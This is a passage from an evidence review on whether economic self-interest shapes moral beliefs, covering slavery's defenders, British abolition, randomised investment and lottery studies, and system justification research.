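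In all three cases the slaveholder's reply depends partly on a factual claim about what Black people were like or what they wanted. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson answers the common claim that slaves were happier than Northern wage labourers by pointing out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask for masters. This is excellent evidence, but slaveholders could explain it away too. In 1851 a Louisiana doctor, Samuel Cartwright, claimed that slaves ran away because of a disease he named drapetomania. Southern courts generally refused to hear Black witnesses against white people. Laws against teaching slaves to read helped produce the ignorance that slaveholders cited as a reason for keeping them enslaved.

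Some slaveholders reasoned rather well from premises they had strong motives not to examine, so Anderson's evidence does not show that they were bad at reasoning. The history also leaves open how much of the resistance came from interest, since many Northerners who owned no slaves held the same beliefs about race, and people can cling to a belief simply because everyone nearby shares it.

Two of Anderson's examples fit this second explanation better. The first is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. Newton stopped earning his living from slave voyages when he left the sea in 1754, but he did not publish his condemnation of the trade until 1788, so his old income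 can't be the whole reason for his long silence.

The second is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once but proposed a scheme under which most people then being born into slavery would have remained slaves for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to racial bias. But Condorcet also feared that sudden emancipation would ruin slaveholders and the colonial economy, whereas votes for women threatened no comparable fortunes. If that fear explains the difference, his reasoning was still flawed, because he let the owners' losses count against the slaves' freedom. Owners had made their interest look like a public interest, even to a philosopher who thought they were violating people's rights.

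### What slavery left behind

A moral outlook that interest helped to create might outlast that interest. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, tested this by examining whether the share of a Southern county's population that was enslaved in 1860 predicted the attitudes of white people living there in recent decades. Their main data came from surveys of more than 40,000 white people in 1,329 counties between 2006 and 2011. They compared counties within the same state and adjusted for conditions in 1860 such as population, farm values, inequality in landownership and access to railways.

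In counties where the enslaved share of the population had been 20 percentage points higher, the share of white residents who identified as Democrats was on average 2.3 points lower, and the share who supported affirmative action was 3 points lower. White residents also scored 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale of racial resentment, which measured agreement with statements such as the claim that Black people should work their way up as Irish and Jewish immigrants did. In a separate survey that asked people how warmly they felt towards each race on a scale from 0 to 100, the gap in favour of white people was 7 points wider.

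Counties with many slaves may have differed from others in ways that Acharya and colleagues did not measure, so they made a second estimate using only the variation in slavery predicted by how well a county's soil and climate suited cotton. This estimate showed larger effects than the first. The method works only if cotton suitability affects today's attitudes solely through slavery and not, for example, by keeping a county rural. They could not test that directly, but they found that outside the South, cotton suitability had very little relation to white attitudes, or a relation in the opposite direction.

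White people might instead be reacting to the number of Black people who live near them now. The enslaved share of the population in 1860 is closely correlated with the Black share in 2000, at 0.77, but adjusting for the present Black share hardly changed the results. Neither present-day income gaps nor migration seemed to explain them, though the evidence on migration is thinner because the detailed records covered only 1935 to 1940.

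Acharya and colleagues think the decisive period came after emancipation. Planters now had to pay their workers, who could leave, and in some places Black voters greatly outnumbered white ones. Local elites therefore had reasons to encourage violence and racist norms. Poor white people joined in, even though oppressing Black workers could also lower white wages. Parents passed these attitudes on to their children. In support of this account, the researchers found that slavery's effect had faded most in places that adopted tractors early and so needed fewer farm workers.

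Bateman and Schickler dispute the timing. If legislators from districts with many slaves were already more hostile to Black rights before the war, emancipation cannot have created the geographical pattern. They accept that slavery had a lasting effect on white attitudes, and that racism was strongest where people most needed to justify coercion, but they find no single moment when the connection arose. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2023), in *Slavery, Politics, and Causality*, maintain that attitudes from before the war cannot easily explain the pattern. The legislators' earlier votes seem to support Bateman and Schickler on this point, although the tractor evidence still suggests that economic incentives after the war helped to sustain the attitudes.

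The study is weaker evidence about moral belief than about politics. People choose a party for many reasons, and someone can oppose affirmative action because they believe the law should generally ignore race. The question about warmth comes closer to measuring racial hostility, but the main analysis of it used only 1,489 people in 50 counties. The effects in the large survey are also modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation for the 20-point difference, so most of the variation in white Southerners' views today has causes other than the local history of slavery.

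### A profitable trade that Britain gave up

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the slaves in most of its colonies, even though it had a large economic interest in slavery. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. If moral beliefs simply followed interest, Britain should have been among the last countries to turn against the slave trade.

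The historian Eric Williams offered an economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that slavery had helped to build British industry but that the sugar colonies were in decline by the time it was abolished. The New York Review of Books quotes him as writing, "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition". Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain killed a healthy part of its own economy. Kaufmann and Pape, citing Drescher among others, call the decline thesis discredited. The production figures are hard to reconcile with it, at least for 1807.

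Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and caused war scares with the United States and Spain. Their estimate of the economic cost includes emancipation as well as naval patrols:

| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
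| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Published total | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The published total matches the sum without West African exports, perhaps because some of those goods also count as supplies to slave traders. Naval, diplomatic and legal costs come to less than 3% of the total, and most of the rest is an estimate of the business Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves. Merchants and shipowners who lost this business may have found other uses for their money and ships. Many of the slave owners who received compensation lived in Britain, so part of that money went from British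 taxpayers to other British people. Voters in 1807 could not have known that they were giving up nearly 2% of national income a year, and they might have objected if they had known.

Even so, suppressing the slave trade did cost Britain money. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Kaufmann and Pape found no material benefit that came close to covering the cost. The naval bases in West Africa were far from the important trade routes, and the hoped-for growth in other African trade did not happen. They conclude that nearly everyone lost money from the effort, including the middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement.

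These Protestants did gain political influence, however, and their cause made progress when one of the main political factions needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they wanted to clean up their own corrupt society, as they believed God required, and saw the slave trade as part of that corruption. They were not acting simply out of selfless concern for distant strangers. The case is still a serious counterexample to the idea that people's moral views follow their economic interests, but it is weaker evidence against the broader idea that people favour moral causes that raise the standing of their own group.

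### Why the movement began when it did

Even if money doesn't explain British abolitionism, moral insight isn't a very good explanation. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that people had long been able to see that slavery was wrong, but they found excuses for it, or thought it was terrible and went on with their day. Brown compares this to the way people now regard eating meat. He thinks the puzzle is why some people acted against slavery in the late 1780s, when so many before them had only disapproved.

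His answer is that the American Revolution created the conditions for a movement against slavery. People in the British Empire had kept a kind of "conspiracy of silence" about slavery because everyone except the slaves benefited from it. When the empire split, the two sides' interests conflicted, which gave each a reason to bring slavery up. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side was eager to give anything up, but by using slavery as an accusation, both conceded that it was shameful.

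Abolitionists also had other purposes. The Quakers, many of whom had owned slaves, first turned against slaveholding partly as a test of religious purity within their own community. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important organiser in England, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think these motives made them insincere. The Quakers are also an exception to Anderson's pessimistic findings, because their community included slaveholders and still persuaded itself to give up slavery. It helped that they could expel members who refused to comply.

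Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British pressure. The argument made in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a podcast about how to do good, is that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once, whereas an inevitable change would probably have started independently in several places. This is suggestive, but it is only one case. Cheap printing, an elected parliament and a large middle class may have made such a movement likely, and Britain may just have had them early. Once Britain was pressing other countries to abolish slavery, nobody could observe what those countries would have done alone. Brown also says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, which overlooks Haiti, where enslaved people began to free themselves by revolt in 1791.

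In his *Tawney Lecture 2019* (2020), the economic historian Gavin Wright gives economic interest a smaller role than Williams did. He agrees that slavery was vital to British commerce in the eighteenth century. After 1815, British manufacturers found customers all over the world and no longer depended on slave colonies to buy their goods. Slavery was still very profitable for slaveholders, but it "no longer seemed essential" to the wider economy. Wright argues that business interests therefore had less reason to oppose the antislavery cause, but he rejects the idea that they promoted it.

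Most of the change that Wright describes came after the vote of 1807, so it can't explain that vote. It fits emancipation in 1833 much better. It may also help explain why Britain kept up its naval campaign for so long, since the wider economy could increasingly do without the business it had given up. On this account, a moral movement still has to persuade people, but it has a better chance when the interests against it are narrow.

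What people believed about their interests also mattered. Hammond said in his 1858 speech that "Cotton is king" and that nobody would dare make war on it. Wright argues that industry needed cheap cotton but that cheap cotton did not need slavery. After the Civil War, white farmers in the Piedmont, the upland region east of the Appalachians, grew much of the new crop, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its pre-war level. Slaveholders did stand to lose a fortune in human property. The claim that the industrial world would collapse along with them was wrong, but believing it was very useful to them and their customers.

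### How far Anderson's findings reach

Anderson's evidence about failed arguments comes mainly from the United States, and critics object that she draws general conclusions about moral progress from a single country. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) also discusses Haiti and Jamaica, but that lecture is about how former slaves and former masters fought over the terms of free labour. It therefore adds little evidence on whether argument could have persuaded the masters before emancipation.

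The objection does little to weaken her narrower finding. A planter in Jamaica or Brazil could have used Furman's reply to the Golden Rule just as easily, because it depends on beliefs about rank and race that slaveholders there also held. Britain is also not a clear case of slaveholders being persuaded by argument. West Indian planters resisted emancipation for years, and Parliament gave slave owners £20 million in compensation. Abolitionists won large numbers of people over mostly among shopkeepers, artisans and churchgoers who had never owned anybody. These people paid a little more for sugar, but ending slavery did not threaten their livelihoods or their opinion of themselves.

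The British case counts against the broader conclusion that moral argument achieves little unless the oppressed themselves force the issue. British campaigners built a mass movement in the 1780s with petitions, pamphlets and a diagram of a crowded slave ship, and Brown remarks that they hardly asked enslaved people what they wanted. Resistance by enslaved people also mattered, most obviously in Haiti and in the large Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32, shortly before emancipation. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Parliament was responding to both. Laws against cruelty to animals are a simpler counterexample, since animals cannot campaign for themselves.

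## Do people's moral views change when their economic interests change?

Historians can compare slaveholders with their neighbours, but nobody can find out what a particular slaveholder would have believed if he had owned no slaves. Surveys have the same problem. Richer people tend to oppose redistribution more than poorer people do. They may oppose it because they would have to pay for it, but people who already admire hard work and dislike taxes may be more likely to get rich. To separate these explanations, researchers look for cases in which people received money or property by chance.

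### A small stake in the stock market

*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) reports an experiment that gave people a stake in the stock market. In the spring of 2016, the researchers recruited about 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never invested in shares. They chose 1,560 of them by lottery to receive £50 each to divide among the shares of three companies. For six weeks, these participants could change their investments every weekend, and they lost a tenth of their money if they skipped a week. Another 311 made the same choices with imaginary money, 312 put real money into assets that tracked the ratings of American baseball teams, and 520 invested in nothing. The surveys about social and political views were made to look unrelated to the investing, so that participants would not guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

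The main questions were whether people's economic positions reflect their achievements, whether those who don't get ahead have only themselves to blame, whether rich and poor differ only in the circumstances of their birth, and whether incomes should be more equal. Several of these claims are legitimating beliefs, or denials of them. By the end, people who had received real shares had moved to the right by 11–14% of the distance between the average Labour voter and the average Conservative voter. The lower figure includes people who received the offer but never invested, and the higher one estimates the effect on those who did. Judging by the numbers in an earlier draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo 2017), the shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that the effect had largely persisted a year later.

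Making money does not seem to have caused the change. About a quarter of the investors gained, 38% lost, and the rest finished within £2 of where they started. How far their views moved did not depend significantly on how well they did. The investors also became more confident that ordinary people can invest successfully. Margalit and Shayo conclude that people grew more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

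The experiment gives better evidence that trading shares changed people's views than that the money had to be real. The effects of imaginary money and of baseball assets were too small to distinguish from zero, but these groups were also small. In the draft, the estimated effect of imaginary money is a little under half that of real shares, and the difference could easily be chance.

After the six weeks, support for letting people invest part of their National Insurance contributions in the stock market was about 7.5 percentage points higher among people who had received real shares than among those who had not invested. The Brexit referendum had shaken the markets in the meantime, and support had fallen from 34% to 24% among people who had not invested, but only from about 36% to 32% across all the investing groups. Investing limited the loss of confidence in the market but did not increase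 overall support for the policy.

A similar experiment moved Israelis to the left, which in Israel mainly refers to views on the conflict with the Palestinians. Before the 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, offered 1,036 Jewish voters $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, and compared them with 309 voters who got nothing. The offer raised the vote for parties that supported peace talks by 4–6 percentage points, from 25%, and lowered the vote for parties sceptical of them by 4–5 points, from 36%. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

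Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so Jha and Shayo tested whether investors were just voting to raise the value of their own shares. They made a third of the investors sell everything before election day, and the effect was at least as strong in this group. Investors had instead become more likely to think that peace would help the Israeli economy. Their views on redistribution moved slightly to the right, if at all, which is weak support for the English result.

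Later work on the same two experiments found similar effects. *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (Jha, Shayo and Weiss) found that investing raised the share of participants in Israel who thought most others could be trusted by about 6 percentage points, from 24%. The researchers had expected this only where share prices rose, but it also happened where prices fell. *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure* (Jha, 2026) found that investing raised the vote to remain in the European Union among participants in England by 2.5–3.1 percentage points. That estimate is shaky, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3–6% of the time even if investing had no effect. There is firmer evidence that investors came to associate the EU with economic prosperity.

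### Land and lottery money

Gaining a house plot changes a person's economic interests far more than gaining fifty pounds. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing that it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. When the province passed a law to buy them out and give the land to the squatters, eight owners accepted the compensation and five went to court. Some squatters therefore got legal title, mostly between 1989 and 1991, while neighbours who had arrived at the same time were still waiting more than a decade later. For *Property Rights and Beliefs* (2004), Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky surveyed both groups in 2003, along with a sample of Buenos Aires residents.

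| Belief | Squatters without title | Squatters with title | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without the support of a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for income, education and house size. The difference in the last row is not significant. This result fits poorly with the idea that people adopt whatever beliefs justify their good fortune, because the belief that effort is rewarded would best justify having property, and the other three beliefs have less to do with who deserves what. It is also possible that insecurity gave the squatters without title unusual views, since those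 with title ended up thinking much like everyone else in the city.

Lotteries can change people's wealth by much more, but studies of lottery winners have had conflicting results. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian*, followed British people from year to year, using 541 reports of wins over £500. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18% of these winners switched to them, compared with 13% of non-winners. Winners also became more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

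But a £500 prize gives its winner almost no new reason to want lower taxes, so self-interest does not easily explain such a large effect. The survey also did not record how many tickets people bought. Powdthavee and Oswald partly addressed this by comparing the same people across years, but someone who starts gambling more may be changing in other ways too.

*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) studied much larger prizes and used a better comparison group. The researchers surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draws, without mentioning lotteries, and compared big winners with similar players who had won little or nothing. They published their analysis plan in advance. For every $100,000 won, opposition to taxes on capital rose by 0.044 standard deviations, mainly because winners were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and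 inheritance. The effect seemed to fade as people spent the money, which would be expected if they cared about a wealth tax in proportion to how much they would pay.

Brännlund and colleagues found that winning money did not significantly change people's attitudes to redistribution or how acceptable they found various questionable behaviours. If anything, winners became less likely to think that success comes from hard work. Swedes with higher incomes oppose redistribution more than other Swedes, but winning money did not have this effect, so something that usually comes with a high income, such as education or family background, probably explains much of the difference. The researchers also asked three of the questions used in Buenos Aires and found no effect on the answers, but Swedish winners already had secure homes, so this is not a close replication.

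The effect of wealth on beliefs about merit could be larger than the Swedish lottery study suggests. Lottery winners know that their money came from luck, but someone who built up a business over twenty years can tell herself that she earned it all, and may be much more tempted to conclude that other rich people earned theirs too. This is hard to test because experimenters can't assign successful careers at random.

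### Bias, information and experience

If a person's moral views change after her economic position does, self-interest may have biased her judgment. But she may also have learned something relevant, or her new way of life may have made some considerations feel more important. Suppose a tenant buys a house and starts to oppose rent control. She may just want her property to be worth more. Or she may have learned how much repairs cost, which a tenant could also accept as a reason to oppose rent control. Or looking after a house may have made her identify more with landlords.

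Laboratory experiments can isolate bias by giving people the same information and different stakes. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had volunteers play the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same file, but those playing the injured motorcyclist thought a fair settlement would be considerably higher than those playing the defendant did. When people read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap was smaller and more pairs reached agreement. Since both sides had the same information, their stakes must have influenced how they read it.

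The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Di Tella and colleagues describe research on American teachers' pay negotiations, in which each side compared its own school district with others that supported its case. These biased comparisons were associated with strikes. The bias also appears when no money is at stake. In a 1954 study, Princeton students who watched a football match against Dartmouth saw the Dartmouth team commit two or three times as many fouls as their own, while Dartmouth students saw both teams commit the same number.

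These experiments show that people's judgments of fairness can shift in their own side's favor within about an hour. But the experiments tested how people apply a standard to a particular dispute, and both sides presumably agreed that an injured person should receive fair compensation. Nobody has shown that briefly playing a defendant changes a person's general views about justice.

This kind of bias explains rather little in the field experiments. Israeli investors who had already sold their shares had nothing to gain from voting for peace, and English investors moved to the right whether they made or lost money. The Israeli results are more consistent with learning. Investors paid more attention to financial news, and Jha and Shayo estimate that greater concern with the economy and higher expectations of what peace would do for it together account for about 30% of the increase in support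 for peace initiatives. If those expectations were accurate, people without shares would have had the same reason to change their minds.

Learning is a worse explanation of what happened in England. Six weeks of watching share prices might teach someone how markets work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether poor people have only themselves to blame. Participants seem to have become more comfortable with the stock market and, as a result, with the distribution of wealth in general. This could have happened without self-interest, but their new view still favoured the well-off more than their reasons justified. That is the kind of bias that matters for common-sense morality, and asking participants whether they stood to gain would not have detected it.

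### How well self-interest predicts political views

Most political scientists would not expect self-interest to have large effects on political views. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, summarises a 1990 review by David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who found that measures of self-interest had a statistically significant effect on political attitudes only about a quarter of the time, and that the effect was usually small. The economist Bryan Caplan defended this consensus on Econlib in 2015. He asks graduate students to look for cases where self-interest strongly predicts political views, and reports that most find nothing or almost nothing.

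Caplan was criticising a book by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who think the consensus is wrong. They argue in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* that self-interest is a major influence on public opinion, though not the only one. They restated the case in an academic article, *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (Weeden and Kurzban, 2017), noting that researchers in the 1950s had thought self-interest was central to opinions on welfare policy. Kurzban conceded in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* that self-interest may not matter on issues remote from everyday life.

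Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Suppose a woman who lives on disability benefits joins the party that defends them. A researcher who compares her only with other members of that party will find that her benefits make little difference to her opinions, because the comparison leaves out their effect on her choice of party. Studies that adjust for party and ideology can therefore underestimate the effect of self-interest. Without any adjustments, though, a study can overestimate it, since people on benefits also differ from others in age, health and upbringing.

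The answer also depends on what counts as an interest. Weeden and Kurzban apply the idea to marijuana and affirmative action as well as to taxes. A broad definition can include real stakes unrelated to income, such as a minority's interest in laws against discrimination. But if it also includes a churchgoer's interest in living among people who share her standards, interests become hard to tell from values, and the claim that interests explain values loses most of its content. On a narrow, financial definition, the Swedish lottery study supports Weeden and Kurzban about taxes on capital and the older consensus about nearly everything else. The study cannot test their claims about race or religion, because winning a lottery changes neither.

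### From individuals to a society

These studies changed the economic position of a few people and left the rest of society as it was, including who ran the schools and owned the newspapers. They therefore test whether a person's own interests shape her moral views, but not whether the interests of the powerful shape everyone's views. Landlords' moral views, for example, can spread among tenants who never reason from self-interest.

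Self-interest and opinion would be weakly linked if a dominant class had been very successful at spreading its morality, because rich and poor would then give similar answers about who deserves what. But the link would be just as weak if people formed their moral views by thinking carefully about fairness, or by copying their grandparents. Caplan's consensus therefore counts against crude theories in which everybody believes whatever serves their economic interests, but it is weak evidence on whether power biases a society's morality. Evidence on whether people accept a social order that harms them is more relevant.

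The effects on a whole society also can't be estimated by simply multiplying these results. The English participants made a decision every week, whereas most people with a pension fund hardly look at it. If everyone became an investor, political parties would also change what they offered. Effects may differ between countries too. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions and found opposite effects on commitment to fixed moral rules in richer and poorer countries.

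Some politicians and activists have hoped to change a whole society's views by changing people's economic interests. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to let Americans invest part of their Social Security savings in the stock market, the conservative activist Grover Norquist argued that more shareholders would mean a permanent Republican majority. The plan failed, so nobody knows whether he was right. Margalit and Shayo suggest on VoxEU that financial markets could sustain their own growth in a similar way, because people who take part in them become more willing to support their expansion. After six weeks of investing £50, participants in their study had moved towards a view of merit and inequality that suits people with large fortunes in shares.

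## Do people who lose by a social order accept the morality that supports it?

A landlord benefits from believing that his tenants owe him gratitude. It is harder to see why a tenant would believe this too, since the belief helps keep his own rent high. Marxists call the tenant's belief false consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology, Friedrich Engels used the phrase more narrowly in 1893, for thinkers' failure to notice the material causes of their own ideas. Later Marxists applied it to workers who think like their employers.

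The psychologist John Jost, in *Negative Illusions*, defines false consciousness as holding false beliefs that go against one's social interest and so help keep oneself or one's group at a disadvantage. He lists six types, including failure to notice an injustice and fatalism about changing it. Under this definition, a belief that harms the person who holds it counts only if it is also false. A tenant who thinks he should pay his debts has a belief that costs him money, but most people would say he is right. Surveys can therefore show that poor people agree with a norm that harms them, but can't establish that they are mistaken to agree.

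### A motive to defend the system

In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) observed that people in disadvantaged groups often share the unflattering stereotypes that others have of them. Psychologists had explained stereotypes as a way of defending oneself or one's group, which Jost and Banaji call ego justification and group justification. Neither explains why people would think badly of their own group. Jost and Banaji therefore proposed a third process, system justification, which leads people to see existing social arrangements as legitimate even at the expense of their own interests and their group's.

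In 1994 they attributed this mainly to the way people process information in an ideological environment. For example, a tenant's daughter might think tenants are lazy simply because she has heard it all her life. Later versions of the theory add that people want to believe the system is fair. *Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries* summarises the needs behind this motive as reducing threat and anxiety, seeing society as orderly, and staying in harmony with other people. A tenant who decides that the landlord deserves his land can feel less angry, make sense of who owns what, and get along with neighbours who admire the landlord.

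The theory's strongest prediction is that the worst off may sometimes defend the system most. It comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. A rich person can think well of herself, her group and the system without conflict. A poor person may think that the system harms him and that he helps keep it going by putting up with it. He can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair, and the more it harms him, the more discomfort he has to relieve. Jost and his colleagues expected this mainly in unequal countries where people believe in merit and are free to protest, because the poor there would feel more responsible for their position.

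But the tenant could also relieve the discomfort by deciding that the landlord is a thief and that it would be foolish to say so before the harvest is in. The idea of dissonance doesn't explain why he would admire the landlord instead, so the prediction that he will depends heavily on the evidence.

### The survey evidence

The first evidence suggested that people who lose by a social order do accept the morality that supports it. Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2003) used five national surveys from the United States in *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*. People with low incomes were more likely than others to support limits on criticism of the government. They were also more likely to think that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard, and more than 80% of the poorest respondents agreed with this. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials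 more than high-income Latinos did, and were more likely to think that the government is run for the benefit of all.

Some of these questions are poor measures of whether people think the system is fair. Someone can believe that high pay makes people work harder and still resent his own low pay. The results about Latinos are more relevant, but they concern one group in one country.

*Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) reports a much larger test, using two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together covered 151,794 people. On average, low-status people usually saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or the two groups barely differed. Brandt also found little or no sign that low-status people saw the system as more legitimate than high-status people did where inequality was high or civil liberties were strong,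 as had been predicted.

Later cross-national studies mostly agree with Brandt:

| Study | People | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues, 2020 | 12,788 | 30 | People who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate |
| Valdes and colleagues, 2024 | 24,009 | 42 | People with more income and education justified the system slightly more |
| Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025 | 48,802 | 28 | Often the reverse of the prediction, even where inequality was high |

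In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social status. People on the top rung rated the system's legitimacy higher than people on the bottom rung did, by about 15% of the scale. The researchers tested eight hypotheses about when this relationship might reverse, and it never did. However, most of the participants were students, and few students are among the worst off in any country.

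*A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a broader sample, designed to match each country's population by age and gender. It did find that poorer or less educated people justified the system more in some countries, including Peru, Pakistan and Kenya. People on the left and on the right both justified the system more when their own side was in power, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to defend whatever system exists.

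*Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* (Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data that other researchers had taken as support for the prediction. It found that inequality sometimes narrowed the gap between high-status and low-status people, which is a much weaker result than the original claim.

The prediction may be more accurate for particular hierarchies than for a political system as a whole. In New Zealand, Asians and Pacific Islanders rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they did not rate the political system more highly, and Māori supported it least. Even the higher fairness ratings might reflect recent immigrants comparing New Zealand with the country they left.

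All this counts against the claim that the worst off defend the system *most*, but the dominant ideology thesis requires only the weaker claim that they accept it. A gap of 15% between the top and bottom of society is not large. In the data that Valdes and colleagues used, income, education, age and gender together explained only about 1% of the differences in how far people justified the system. So the poor and the rich gave fairly similar answers, as they would if the rich had taught everyone the same morality. But the average answer was about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the side of disagreement, so any effort to teach these people that their society was fair had not been very successful.

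### Group interest and hope

The psychologists Chuma Kevin Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system, but they think group interest can explain this without a separate motive to justify the system. *Social identity explanations of system justification* (Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2023) defends this account against Jost's criticisms. On this account, people want to think well of the groups they belong to, including their nation, so poor people who call their country's institutions fair may be defending their country. They may also hope that their own group will rise under the present rules, much as supporters of a losing football team can think the league is fair because their team could win next season.

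Some experimental evidence supports the role of hope. *Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more?* (Owuamalam, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,100 women in total. Women who identified strongly with other women supported a system that had historically favoured men, but mostly when they were hopeful about future equality. In the 30-country study, low-status people who believed in social mobility also saw the system as more legitimate. National loyalty seems to matter too. *Cultural Group Norms for Harmony*, which used surveys of 221,297 people in Asia, found that national pride raised trust in government among poorer and less educated people where norms of harmony were strong.

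Other results are less favourable to the idea that disadvantaged people support the system because they are hopeful about the future. In a representative sample of low-income Americans, fewer than a quarter were optimistic about their economic prospects, and those who expected to become rich were no more likely than the rest to see the system as legitimate. This is evidence against personal hope as the explanation, although people could still hope for their group. The thesis *Across borders and time* followed New Zealanders through the 2023 election. Among disadvantaged people whose side had lost, feeling that the system was under threat explained continued support for it better than optimism did, as Jost's theory would suggest.

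The two accounts also make different predictions about loyalty to one's own group. Jost expected disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their group to justify the system less, since their loyalty should discourage it. Owuamalam and his colleagues generally expected them to justify it more, provided they saw differences in status as stable and legitimate. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 84 papers and 395,855 people. In low-status groups, the overall correlation was almost exactly zero, but it was positive where status differences were stable or legitimate, as Owuamalam and his colleagues had predicted. Defenders of system justification theory object to the legitimacy condition because someone who thinks status differences are legitimate already largely justifies the system.

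I expect both processes to occur, but group interest currently has better support as an explanation of the general pattern. The powerful may still influence how people who lose by the order respond to it. If a landlord lets one tenant in a hundred buy a farm and makes sure everyone hears about it, the other ninety-nine may become hopeful and stop complaining. Their hope would then help sustain the arrangement, much as a belief that it was fair would. Whether that hope distorts their understanding would depend on whether they know the odds.

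### What if only the powerful believe it?

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner disputed the assumption behind much of this research in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They argued that dominant beliefs mainly unify the dominant class. In medieval Europe, ideas about chastity, honour and family duty helped landowning families get their children to accept arranged marriages and their younger sons to accept that the eldest would inherit the estate. Peasants had no estates to keep together, and the Church had limited means of teaching them doctrine, so many of them held beliefs that conflicted with it. They worked for the lord because they needed land and because he had armed men who could force them to.

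Abercrombie and his colleagues thought that modern governments and firms have much better means of spreading ideas, but a less coherent set of ideas to spread. Most workers go to work because they have rent to pay, whatever they think of capitalism. But their views about what is fair still affect whether they form unions or vote for higher taxes.

James Scott thought that many subordinate people only pretend to agree. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village that he called Sedaka, where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the poor's paid work. Poor villagers were generally polite to rich farmers in person, but among themselves they called the same farmers stingy, and some stole rice or worked slowly. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript and what they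 say behind their backs the hidden transcript. An outsider who relies on the public transcript will think subordinates are far more contented than they are.

Scott distinguished a thick version of false consciousness, in which subordinates believe that the order is just, from a thin version, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejected the thick version for most cases and doubted the thin one as well, pointing out that serfs and slaves often imagined changing places with their masters. He allowed two exceptions. People may really accept a hierarchy if they expect to move up it, as young men do in societies ruled by their elders, or if their superiors isolate and watch them so closely that they can never talk freely. The first exception is quite similar to Owuamalam's account of hope.

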